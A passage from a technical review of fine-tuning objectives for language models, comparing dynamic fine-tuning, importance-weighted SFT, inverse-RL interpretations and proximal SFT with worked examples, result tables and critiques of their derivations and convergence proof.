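Wu and colleagues regard the weight $1/\pi_\theta$ as the flaw in SFT. When the model gives a demonstrated answer a low probability, the weight becomes very large. They argue that this produces oversized, unstable gradients and makes the model overfit rare exact matches, and that it helps explain why SFT generalises worse than RL. Their remedy is to multiply the loss by the probability, which cancels the weight. In practice they do this for each token:

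$$L^{\text{DFT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb E_{(x,y^*)\sim D}\Big[\sum_t \operatorname{sg}\big(\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid s_t)\big)\,\log\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The stop-gradient operator, sg, makes the software treat the probability as a constant during differentiation. The change takes one line of code and needs no reward model or extra sampling.

They trained five open models on 100,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath-CoT, a collection of mathematics problems, and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. Each score below is the average accuracy, in per cent, over 16 sampled attempts.

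| Model | Before training | After SFT | After DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 15.66 points with DFT and 2.09 with SFT. SFT lowered scores on some of the harder benchmarks. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, it reduced the 7B Qwen model's score from 6.68% to 2.48%, while DFT raised it to 8.56%. DFT also beat SFT at all four learning rates that Wu and colleagues tried on the 1.5B model. SFT did much better with better training data. After three passes over solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, SFT gained 13.24 points and DFT gained 22.27.

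The method failed on factual questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers from Wikipedia, SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. Wu and colleagues conclude that weighting by the model's confidence reinforces its existing predictions, which does not help when the aim is to teach it something new.

### Does the inverse probability do any harm?

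The results are large, but they don't establish the diagnosis. Li and colleagues object that the factor $1/\pi_\theta$ cancels out of the actual update in expectation, because the model samples the demonstrated token with probability $\pi_\theta$. This leaves the usual gradient on the logits, in which no entry can exceed one.

| Probability of the demonstrated token | Weight $1/\pi_\theta$ | SFT push on its logit | DFT push on its logit |
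|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

As the probability falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the weight grows a hundredfold, but the SFT push grows by only 11%. The weight would matter if we trained by sampling from the model and waiting for an exact match. At a probability of 0.001, an average of 999 in 1,000 samples would produce no update, and the other would produce a huge one. SFT computes the average directly from the demonstration, so it has none of this variance.

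The derivation also doesn't make SFT on-policy, though *GFT*, which repeats it, calls SFT a special case of on-policy RL. When the derivation is applied to single tokens, the prefixes still come from the dataset. When it is applied to whole answers, the model nominally writes everything, but every answer other than $y^*$ has a reward of zero, so the update uses only the prefixes of $y^*$.

The diagnosis is still partly right, because SFT does push hardest on the tokens to which the model gives the lowest probability. Li and colleagues call this a major source of both its effectiveness and its fragility. A surprising token may carry new information, or it may be an error or an arbitrary choice of wording, and the loss treats these cases the same way. That is a reason to consider reweighting, but it doesn't determine in which direction to reweight. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* starts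 from a similar RL interpretation, but its success-rate baseline emphasises what is hard for the model. DFT emphasises what is easy for it, and these opposite remedies can hardly both follow from the same formula.

### What DFT maximises

Since $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi$, the DFT gradient is the gradient of the probability, as Wu and colleagues show in their appendix. SFT instead maximises the logarithm of the probability. With one demonstration, this difference changes only the size of the step, but with several conflicting demonstrations it changes which policy is optimal.

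Suppose that two continuations of a prefix are both valid, and that the demonstrations use the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. Let $p$ be the model's probability for the first, and suppose it never uses a third. Then

$$\text{SFT maximises } 0.6\log p+0.4\log(1-p),\qquad \text{DFT maximises } 0.6\,p+0.4\,(1-p)=0.4+0.2\,p .$$

The SFT objective peaks at $p=0.6$, so the model learns the proportions in the data. The DFT objective keeps rising until $p=1$, where the model gives the second continuation zero probability. If the data were split 50/50, the DFT objective would be flat, and the model could end up at any $p$.

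A result in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) shows how this happens. SFT with fixed weights fits a target distribution proportional to the data's distribution times the weights. In DFT the weights are the model's own probabilities, so the target moves as the model does. Suppose the data and the model both give two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The target is then proportional to 0.6 × 0.6 and 0.4 × 0.4, which is 0.69 to 0.31. When the model reaches 0.69, the target moves to 0.77, and when it reaches 0.77, the target moves to 0.84. Each round multiplies the odds by 1.5.

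This tendency can be useful if the second continuation is a mistake, since SFT would copy it and DFT would remove it. Wu and colleagues suggest robustness to noisy data as one possible reason DFT works. They also found that SFT raised the probabilities of the training tokens fairly evenly, whereas DFT raised some and lowered others. The tokens DFT left least likely were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let", which appear where a writer often has several good options.

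DFT on whole answers maximises $\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$, which is also the expected reward when an exact match earns 1 and everything else earns 0. Unlike SFT, it therefore follows the gradient of a genuine RL objective, though a strange one, because a correct solution in different words earns nothing. When Wu and colleagues weighted the loss by the probability of the whole answer, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.75, slightly below its 15.92 before training. Such probabilities are tiny (a 100-token answer with 0.9 at every token has about 0.00003) and vary enormously between examples. The token-by-token version scored 31.58, but it maximises the sum of the token probabilities along the demonstrated text, which is not the expected reward of any answer the model writes.

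Two experiments suggest that much of the gain comes from concentrating probability rather than from correcting a reward. In the first, Wu and colleagues sampled four answers per problem from the 1.5B model itself and kept about 140,000 correct ones. SFT on a model's own correct answers begins as a policy gradient, so DFT has little to correct. Yet SFT scored 23.97 and DFT scored 35.43, above GRPO's 32.00. In the second, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the same model with ordinary SFT and froze it. They then trained only small gates that rescale the learned changes, solely to lower the entropy of the model's predictions. This stage used no demonstrated tokens as targets, but the average on the five benchmarks rose from 15.5 to 37.8.

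The test procedure probably contributes to the improvement too. Wu and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unaltered, so a model that gives some probability to poor tokens will sometimes pick one. A sharper model picks fewer of them even if it has learned no new mathematics. This explanation is an inference, but it also fits the failure on factual questions, since sharpening can't correct a wrong answer that the model already rates as most likely.

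### SFT as a lower bound

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, make a weaker claim than equality. They assume that a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ wrote a collection of answers and that someone then kept only the good ones. With a reward $R$ of 1 for a kept answer and 0 for a discarded one, the importance ratio turns the model's expected reward into an average over the reference policy's answers:

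$$J(\theta)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}R(y)\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[R(y)\Big(1+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big)\right].$$

The inequality is $u\ge 1+\log u$, which holds for every positive $u$, with equality only at $u=1$. On the right-hand side, only the log-probability of the kept answers depends on the model, and this is the SFT objective up to a constant factor. Qin and Springenberg acknowledge that the idea has a long history in RL as reward-weighted regression.

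If the three-token model is the reference policy and the second and third tokens are correct, the expected reward is $p_2+p_3$ and the bound is $0.3+0.2\log(p_2/0.2)+0.1\log(p_3/0.1)$.

| Model's probabilities | Expected reward | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the reference policy | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| (0, 0.667, 0.333), the SFT solution | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| (0, 0.98, 0.02) | 1.00 | 0.46 |
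| (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | 0.90 | 0.63 |

The bound equals the reward at the reference policy, so a model that starts there and raises the bound must end up with a higher reward. Further away, raising the bound can lower the reward, as it does from the third row to the fourth. Qin and Springenberg point out that the bound loosens as the model moves away from the reference policy during training.

The derivation assumes that rewards are never negative. The importance ratio also requires that the reference policy could have written anything the model might write. Without this second condition, the inequality still holds for non-negative rewards, but the equality before it doesn't. Training should also start from the reference policy. When that policy's probabilities are unavailable, Qin and Springenberg approximate it by first imitating the whole unfiltered dataset.

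Ordinary SFT on text from people or a stronger model starts somewhere else. If all the reference policy's answers are correct, the bound simplifies to

$$J(\theta)\ge 1-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

The divergence in this bound is the total over the whole answer. Once it exceeds 1, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative, since rewards of 0 or 1 can't average below zero. For the bound to stay positive on a 1,000-token answer, the average divergence per token would have to be below 0.001. In the earlier example of data in proportions 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergence at one token was 0.092, so eleven such tokens would bring the total above 1.

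### Tightening the bound

Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by replacing $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ inside the logarithm with an auxiliary distribution $q$. The part that depends on the model becomes

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,R(y)\,\log\pi_\theta(y)\right].$$

This is importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT), which weights each kept answer by $q/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If $q$ equals the current model, the bound is exact at that model and its gradient is the true policy gradient. The weight is then the ratio of the whole answer's probability under the current model to its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Cao and colleagues found that a consistent off-policy update must have this same weight when there is no KL penalty.

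Unlike DFT, iw-SFT divides by the demonstrator's probabilities. When both continuations in the 60/40 example are valid, this cancels the effect of how often each one appears in the data. The average gradient is then the gradient of $p+(1-p)$, which is zero, so exact iw-SFT leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. RL should do the same when every available choice earns full reward.

In a toy problem from the same paper, the mixture should change. One action earns a reward half the time and the other always earns it. If the data contain the two equally often, filtering leaves twice as many examples of the better action, so a model trained with SFT learns to choose it two thirds of the time, for an average reward of 0.83. Qin and Springenberg found that with importance weights, the model learns to choose it every time.

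Whole-answer ratios vary widely, so in practice $q$ is a lagged copy of the model. For language models, Qin and Springenberg also clip the token ratios to between 0.2 and 1.8. Clipping makes the bound less tight, but the bound still holds because the inequality is true for any positive $q$. They report that iw-SFT scores 66.7% on AIME 2024 and 64.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and that it beats ordinary SFT on the same data. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The DFT group compared the two methods with training cut to one pass, and DFT scored higher than iw-SFT on four of five models but lower on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 37.15 against 39.60.

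*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) brings DFT into the same framework before adding a KL anchor. It chooses a $q$ proportional to the reference policy's probability times the model's, over correct answers only, and states that the resulting bound is strictly tighter than SFT's whenever the model's probabilities differ between demonstrations. The proof compares only the terms that contain the log-probability. It leaves out terms that depend on $q$ but not on the model, and a comparison of two choices of $q$ has to include them. With those terms restored, the three-token model at the reference policy has an SFT bound of 0.30, which is exact, and a DFT bound of −0.25. At (0, 0.98, 0.02), the DFT bound is the tighter one, at 0.997 compared with 0.46 for SFT. So the DFT bound can be much tighter late in training, but the theorem as stated doesn't hold for the full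 bounds.

### Rewards inferred from the model

Other derivations reverse the question and ask what reward would make the fine-tuned model's behaviour optimal. This is inverse RL. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024) had used it to learn a separate reward model from demonstrations. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, argue that SFT already does so implicitly. They treat the logits as values $Q(s,a)$ and define $V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, so that the log-probability of a token is $Q-V$. Along an answer, this gives

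$$\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

When summed over tokens, the $V$ terms cancel between neighbouring tokens, leaving the rewards $r$ and a term for the starting prefix. Under this definition, the SFT objective is provably a special case of inverse soft-Q learning, an existing inverse-RL method. The proof requires undiscounted rewards, text that grows by appending tokens, and no extra penalty on the reward.

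The claim is exact, but it holds even for bad models, because any softmax model is optimal for some reward of this kind if the objective also rewards entropy. The inferred reward is useful only to the extent that the demonstrations are good. *Beyond Imitation* uses this reward to train SFT models further with REINFORCE. It computes the reward by subtracting the log-probabilities of a checkpoint saved halfway through SFT from those of the final SFT model. The resulting models improved on their SFT versions across four base models and four instruction-following benchmarks.

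Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. DPO takes the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ and solves it for the reward, which gives $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{base}})$ plus a constant. With $\beta=0.1$, the three tokens in the first section's big SFT step have implied rewards of −0.042, +0.008 and +0.118. Wang and colleagues describe SFT as a special case of learning such a reward, in which the KL term no longer depends on the policy and so doesn't restrain the update. Their first remedy is a lower learning rate, which gives relative gains of up to 25% on instruction following.

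### Identities, bounds and interpretations

| Statement | Status | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| The SFT gradient is a policy gradient with an exact-match reward and a weight of $1/\pi_\theta$ | Identity between gradients | The weight stays fixed during differentiation |
| DFT on whole answers is a policy gradient | Identity, with a real objective | Other correct answers earn nothing |
| SFT is a case of inverse soft-Q learning | Identity between objectives | The reward is inferred from the model |
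| SFT on filtered data maximises a lower bound on expected reward | Bound | Non-negative rewards; tight only at the reference policy |
| The weight $1/\pi_\theta$ explains why SFT generalises poorly | Interpretation | The weight cancels in the actual update |
| DFT works because it corrects the reward | Interpretation | Concentrating probability may explain much of the gain |

Of these, only the lower bound gives a reason to limit how far the model moves, and it concerns the model's distance from the source of the data. That source is the base model if the model wrote the data itself. If a person or another model wrote the data, the bound favours moving towards that demonstrator and gives no reason to stay close to a recent copy of the model, which is what a clipped update does.

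## How does proximal supervised fine-tuning work?

PSFT limits how fast training can raise the probability of a demonstrated token, relative to a recent copy of the model. Zhu and colleagues, who presented the method at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, took PPO's clipped objective, set every advantage to 1 and averaged over a fixed dataset $D$ instead of the model's own samples:

$$L^{\text{PSFT}}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{(s_t,a_t)\sim D}\Big[\min\big(r_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\big)\Big].$$

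As in PPO, $r_t$ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the old policy. Training maximises this quantity, although the paper calls it a loss.

With an advantage of 1, the lower end of the clipping interval never matters. If the ratio drops below $1-\epsilon$, the clip function returns $1-\epsilon$, which is larger than the ratio, so the minimum is the ratio itself. The whole expression therefore reduces to

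$$\min(r_t,\ 1+\epsilon).$$

The lower limit in PPO matters only for tokens with negative advantages, which PSFT doesn't have. At $\epsilon=0.28$, the value in the main experiments, a demonstrated token stops contributing to the gradient once it is 28% more likely than under the old policy, while one that has become less likely always contributes.

### The gradient

The old policy is a constant during differentiation, so $\nabla_\theta r_t=\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}=r_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. This gives

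$$\nabla_\theta L^{\text{PSFT}}=\mathbb E_{(s_t,a_t)\sim D}\big[r_t\,\mathbf 1[r_t\le 1+\epsilon]\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\big].$$

The SFT gradient is the same average without the two factors in front. PSFT is therefore SFT with each token weighted by its ratio, or by zero if the ratio is above 1.28. For a token with an old probability of 0.1, the pushes on its logit are as follows.

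| Current probability | Ratio | SFT push | PSFT push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 0.88 | 1.06 |
| 0.13 | 1.3 | 0.87 | 0 |

The behaviour in the first row is odd for a method meant to preserve what a model knows. If updates on other examples have halved a demonstrated token's probability, PSFT corrects this half as strongly as SFT would. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) criticises PPO for the same behaviour on tokens with positive advantages, and in PSFT every token has a positive advantage. In the paper's example, a token whose probability has fallen from 0.9 to 0.1 gets a weight of only 1/9. Tokens whose probability has risen get more weight, which raises their probability further and increases their weight again. In PSFT, the clip stops this loop when the probability ratio reaches 1.28.

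The clip depends on how far a token's probability has moved since the last refresh of the old policy, not on how unlikely the token was to begin with. A demonstrated token with probability 0.0001 has a ratio of one just after a refresh, so it gets the full SFT gradient. Zhu and colleagues write that if the dataset deviates significantly from the model's distribution, the tokens concerned have no gradient, which avoids large updates, but the formula doesn't support this.

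Between refreshes, the objective is linear in the token's probability, like the DFT objective, but divided by the old probability. This division matters when demonstrations conflict, as in the earlier example of two continuations that appear 60% and 40% of the time in the data. If the old policy already assigns them these probabilities, the PSFT objective is $p+(1-p)=1$ for any small change in $p$, so the model doesn't change, as under SFT. DFT would keep raising the probability of the more common continuation.

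If the old policy is at 50/50, though, the PSFT objective rises past the SFT optimum of 0.6 until the clip stops it at $p=0.64$. If training fully maximised the objective after each refresh of the old policy, $p$ would go from 0.5 to 0.64, then 0.54, then 0.69. Small steps and frequent refreshes avoid this overshoot.

### The training loop

With the settings that Zhu and colleagues used for mathematics, the algorithm is:

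1. Optionally, train with ordinary SFT for a while as a warm-up.
2. Take a batch of 256 examples and record the model's current probability for every demonstrated token. The model at this moment is the old policy.
3. Split the batch into eight mini-batches of 32 examples.
4. For each mini-batch in turn, divide each token's current probability by its recorded one, drop tokens whose ratio exceeds 1.28, and take one gradient step at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$.
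5. Discard the recorded probabilities and return to step 2 with the next batch, for ten passes over the dataset.

The method needs one recorded number per token, so it doesn't have to keep a second model in memory.

Step 4 is based on a single pass over each batch. Zhu and colleagues don't list the number of passes among their settings, but they trained with verl, an open-source RL framework that splits batches in this way and has a separate setting for the number of passes. The default is one, according to verl's *Config Explanation*. Schulman and colleagues' original PPO algorithm makes several passes over each batch, and they designed the clip to make this safe.

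An epoch, meaning one pass over the whole dataset, has 178 batches. PSFT makes eight updates per batch, or 1,424 per epoch, each at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. The SFT runs used the same batch size without mini-batches, so they made 178 updates per epoch, at a learning rate twenty times higher ($2\times10^{-5}$). PSFT's learning rates over one batch add up to $8\times10^{-6}$, or 40% of the SFT learning rate. The two methods therefore differ in step size as well as objective when compared at these settings.

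### One pass per batch

On the first mini-batch after a refresh, every ratio is one and the gradient is the same as in SFT. Clipping therefore cannot affect an eighth of the examples in a given epoch. If the old policy were refreshed before every update, clipping could not affect any examples, and PSFT would be identical to SFT.

On later mini-batches the ratios differ from one, but only because of updates on *other* examples. Each example appears in one mini-batch, and the model has trained on up to seven other mini-batches before reaching it. Training doesn't use the example again until the next epoch, when the old policy is a different model. So if each batch gets one pass, the clip never limits the effect of a token's own update, which could triple the token's probability.

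The clip instead drops updates that other examples have already made. Suppose the model gives "wait" a probability of 0.01 in the middle of a calculation, and every mini-batch contains many solutions that use it there. The first mini-batch raises the word's probability with full SFT strength. If this brings the probability at similar points in other solutions to 0.0115, the second mini-batch pushes 1.15 times as hard. Once the probability passes 0.0128, these occurrences in the remaining mini-batches contribute nothing. A word that appears thousands of times in a batch can therefore have little more influence than one that appears often enough to reach the limit. This balancing may be useful, but it isn't what "trust region" suggests.

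As in PPO, the limit is also loose, because other tokens' gradients can carry a clipped token past it.

### A limit on speed

As in PPO, the clip never applies to tokens that are already likely, meaning those with an old probability above $1/1.28\approx0.78$ when $\epsilon=0.28$. Rare tokens reach the clipping limit after a very small absolute change in probability.

| Old probability | Limit before the next refresh | Refreshes needed to pass 0.9 |
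|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000128 | 37 |
| 0.01 | 0.0128 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 0.128 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 3 |
| 0.79 | none | 1 |

The last column assumes that the token moves up to its limit at each refresh. After 18 refreshes, a token that began at 0.01 can reach 0.85, and the clip no longer applies to it. Since each epoch has 178 refreshes, a pattern that appears in about one batch in nine could go from 1% to near certainty within an epoch without exceeding any limit. PSFT therefore limits how quickly the model drifts, but it doesn't limit the total drift over training.

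An ablation, meaning an experiment that changes one component to see what it contributes, supports this. When Zhu and colleagues kept the old policy fixed at the starting model throughout training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 13.02% on AIME 2024, compared with 19.38% in the main setting and 11.25% before any training. The fixed-policy run made only about a fifth of the main run's gain. Fixing the old policy also fixes the limits, so a token that starts at a probability of 0.01 gets no gradient of its own once its probability passes 0.0128. That restriction makes it hard for a model to learn a new style of reasoning.

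This evidence is limited because the difference between 13.02 and 19.38 is about two of the thirty problems, and the refresh experiments change the mini-batch size along with the refresh interval. But the result agrees with the arithmetic, and it means that whatever PSFT preserves, it doesn't preserve it by keeping the model within a fixed distance of where it started.

The warm-up weakens the constraint further because it is ordinary SFT with no clipping, and the later clipping only limits change from a model that the warm-up has already altered. Zhu and colleagues found that more warm-up steps improved mathematics scores, but models with a warm-up lost about as much ability to follow instructions as models trained with SFT throughout.

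### Which words the clip removes

Zhu and colleagues found that the tokens the clip affected most were mainly words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which a model uses to interrupt its reasoning and check a step or try another approach. These words became more prominent among the clipped tokens between the first and third epochs. The training data consisted of long worked solutions full of these words, and the starting model was a general assistant that had not been trained on this kind of reasoning.

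This pattern follows from the one-pass argument. The words have low probability at first, so a small absolute increase exceeds their limit, and they occur in nearly every solution, so updates on some examples raise their probability in others. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) found the same dependence on probability in RL. Ratios stayed close to one for tokens whose probability under the sampling policy was near one, and clipping disproportionately affected low-probability tokens, even those with positive advantages.

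RL researchers usually treat this as a defect. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the report on a large reasoning model, says that words such as "However", "Recheck", "Wait" and "Aha" had low probabilities in the base model and reached high ratios, so the clip removed them after the first update on each batch. Because such words often mark forks in the reasoning, the model's developers replaced the clip with a rule called CISPO, which caps the weight but keeps the gradient. With a cap of 1.28, such a rule would give the token in the last row of this section's first table a push of 1.11 instead of zero. Qi and colleagues share the objection and propose restricting an approximate divergence between the two policies instead of the ratio.

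Zhu and colleagues see the same behaviour as an advantage, arguing that it lets the model learn the thinking pattern gradually, without much disturbance to its general abilities. Both views can be right, because an RL developer wants more of these words quickly, while someone fine-tuning a general assistant may prefer a slow change. But a list of clipped words doesn't show that clipping them protects the model's general abilities. One could test this by applying the clip only to these words, or only to the others, and comparing what the model retains.

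In the closest experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained only on tokens where the model's entropy exceeded a threshold, which amounts to setting the advantage to 1 for those tokens and 0 for the rest.

| Tokens used | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26.98 | 28.75 | 62.90 |
| Entropy above 0.3 | 25.21 | 28.65 | 62.48 |
| Entropy above 0.672 | 24.17 | 25.10 | 63.71 |

TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, is the only test here outside mathematics. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the sparser updates may help generalisation. The evidence is a 0.81-point gain on TruthfulQA at the stricter threshold, but there was a small loss at the looser one.

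### Removing the clip

According to the abstract, PSFT avoids entropy collapse, but the ablation suggests that the clip is not the reason. When Zhu and colleagues removed the clip, entropy stayed higher, but gradients were large and unstable, and scores fluctuated strongly during training.

The higher entropy makes sense because the clip limits how far a rare token can rise, and raising a rare token usually spreads the distribution out. In the three-token model, the big SFT step raised the third token from 0.1 to 0.325 and the entropy from 0.80 to 1.05. If the third token had stopped at its limit of 0.128, the entropy would have risen only to about 0.84. Entropy falls when an already likely token becomes nearly certain, and the clip doesn't apply there. With two possible tokens, raising the likelier one from 0.78 to 0.99 reduces the entropy from 0.53 to 0.06 without any clipping. *QUATRO*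 (2026), a paper on trust regions in RL, lists clipping among the causes of entropy collapse because it suppresses updates for improbable answers. The smooth entropy curves in PSFT are therefore probably due more to its small steps than to the clip.

Without the clip, gradients are unstable because the gradient with respect to a token's logit is $r(1-p)$, which has no useful upper limit. If a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.5, this gradient reaches 250. The clip keeps it below 1.28. SFT has no ratio, so its gradient never exceeds 1. The clip therefore fixes an instability that the ratio introduced. The ablation shows that PSFT needs the clip, but not that PSFT is better than SFT.

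A cleaner test would compare PSFT with SFT at the same learning rate and mini-batch size, so that only the weight on each token differed. The closest SFT run in the paper's learning-rate comparison used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ and batches of 256.

PSFT usually worked best with a clipping threshold of 0.2 or 0.28. Higher learning rates caused a larger fraction of tokens to exceed the threshold, as expected if the clip limits how fast the policy changes.

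### Does the trust-region argument apply to fixed data?

Schulman and colleagues needed a trust region in TRPO because the error in their surrogate can become large as the new policy moves away from the old one. The SFT loss has no such error because it is an average over fixed prefixes and tokens, so it means the same thing however far the model moves. In the earlier example with two-token answers, the RL surrogate rose although the new policy never wrote "c" after "b". The SFT loss for the demonstration "b" followed by "c" is infinite for that policy, which reveals the failure. A large SFT step can still overshoot and increase the loss, but we can detect this by recomputing the loss on the same data, whereas in RL we would have to sample new answers.

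One objection is that a low loss on the dataset isn't the real aim. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) attributes forgetting to SFT updates that interact badly with the prefixes the model later generates. In its experiments, mild SFT taught the new skill efficiently, whereas aggressive specialisation could harm unrelated abilities and even performance on the target task.

This is a good reason for caution about large changes, but it differs from the reason for TRPO's constraint. TRPO's error comes from the difference between the old policy's prefixes and the new policy's, and it vanishes as the two policies approach each other. The mismatch in SFT is between the demonstrator's prefixes and the model's own, so it remains even if the model doesn't change.

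The ratio doesn't carry over to supervised fine-tuning either, because the old policy in its denominator didn't generate the demonstrations. Suppose the old policy gives three tokens probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the current policy gives them (0.6, 0.25, 0.15), and they appear in the data in proportions (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The ratio averages exactly 1 over the old policy, as it should, but 1.10 over the data.

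Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this bias and offer the warm-up as a partial remedy, since it brings the old policy closer to the data. But the bias disappears only when the old policy reproduces the proportions in the data, and by then there is nothing left to learn because the average SFT push, $q-p$, is zero.

Liu's analysis of ratio penalties leads to the same conclusion, although he doesn't discuss SFT. He treats the pull towards tokens that are common in the data as an unwanted bias and removes it by adding a free scaling factor for each prefix. If every advantage is 1, the corrected solution is the reference policy itself, so the model learns nothing. PSFT's entire training signal therefore comes from the bias that Liu removes.

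*Preserving Foundational Capabilities in Flow-Matching VLAs through Conservative SFT* (2026) repeats the constant-advantage interpretation for models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. It describes SFT as PPO without a clip, with the old policy's probability set to 1. Taken literally, this gives DFT's objective, because dividing by 1 leaves the probability itself, whereas SFT maximises the logarithm of the probability.

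A genuine correction would divide the probabilities of the model in training by those of the model that wrote the data. PEAR, the method proposed in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), does this. It weights each token by the product of these ratios over the rest of the answer, which measures how plausible the continuation is for the model in training. The paper groups PSFT with methods that use ratios or trust-region-style weights mainly for stability.

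They also tried a simpler version that uses only each token's own ratio, as PSFT does, but with the correct denominator. They then gave each model the same RL training and averaged its accuracy over several mathematics benchmarks.

| Qwen3 base model | SFT, then RL | Single-token ratio, then RL | PEAR, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 9% | 10% | 12% |
| 1.7B | 23% | 18% | 26% |
| 4B | 39% | 38% | 44% |
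| 8B | 36% | 30% | 41% |

The single-token correction did worse than plain SFT for three of the four models. These scores measure how well a model responds to later RL, so they provide little evidence about forgetting. But they suggest that correcting for the source of the data takes more than a per-token ratio, as the analysis by Cao and colleagues implies, and that any benefit of the ratio in PSFT has some other cause.

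### The convergence theorem

An appendix to the PSFT paper proves that the method converges as fast as ordinary SFT. The theorem assumes that the log-probability has bounded second derivatives (by $L$) and bounded gradients (by $G$), and that the learning rate at update $t$ is $\alpha/\sqrt t$. After $T$ updates,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E\big\|\nabla L^{\text{PSFT}}(\theta_t)\big\|^2\le\frac{2\big(L^{\text{PSFT}}(\theta^*)-L^{\text{PSFT}}(\theta_1)\big)}{\alpha\sqrt T}+\frac{\alpha LG^2(1+\epsilon)^2(1+\ln T)}{2T}.$$

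The left-hand side is the average squared size of the gradient. If it shrinks to zero, training approaches a stationary point.

The proof adds up the improvement from every update and bounds the total by the gap between the objective's starting value and its maximum. This requires the objective to stay the same throughout training. In PSFT the objective changes at every refresh, when all the ratios return to 1 and so does the objective's value. That value can then rise by up to 0.28 before the next refresh. With 178 refreshes per epoch, the bound on total improvement grows by almost 50 every epoch, so the proof no longer shows that the gradient must shrink.

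The proof also treats the clipped objective as smooth, but a token's gradient jumps from 1.28 times its SFT value to zero when its ratio reaches 1.28, so the inequality behind each step fails there. Even below that ratio, the stated smoothness constant, $L(1+\epsilon)$, is too small. It should be $(1+\epsilon)(L+G^2)$, because the second derivative of the ratio includes the square of the log-probability's gradient. In the final step, the last term should shrink as $\ln T/\sqrt T$ with the stated learning rates, not $\ln T/T$.

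A corrected version of the theorem for one fixed objective would still guarantee very little. The gradient is zero when the model fits the data, but it is also zero when every demonstrated token has passed its limit, even if the fit is poor. The theorem also has no term for abilities outside the dataset. The fixed objective in the proof corresponds to training with a frozen old policy, and in that setting the model gained less than two points on AIME.

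## What other ways are there to limit drift in supervised training?

PSFT limits how fast a model changes but not how far it ends up from the base model, the model before fine-tuning. The most direct way to limit that distance is to penalise divergence from the base model. Other methods change how strongly training raises the probability of each demonstrated token, without limiting the distance.

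### A KL penalty towards the base model

At some prefix, let $b_k$ be the base model's probability for token $k$, and let $y$ be the demonstrated token. SFT with a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$ minimises

$$L=-\log\pi_\theta(y)+\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}(b\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

The divergence equals $\sum_k b_k\log b_k-\sum_k b_k\log\pi_\theta(k)$, and only the second sum depends on the model being trained. Up to a constant, the loss is therefore

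$$-\sum_k\big(\mathbf 1[k=y]+\lambda b_k\big)\log\pi_\theta(k)=-(1+\lambda)\sum_k m_k\log\pi_\theta(k),\qquad m_k=\frac{\mathbf 1[k=y]+\lambda b_k}{1+\lambda}.$$

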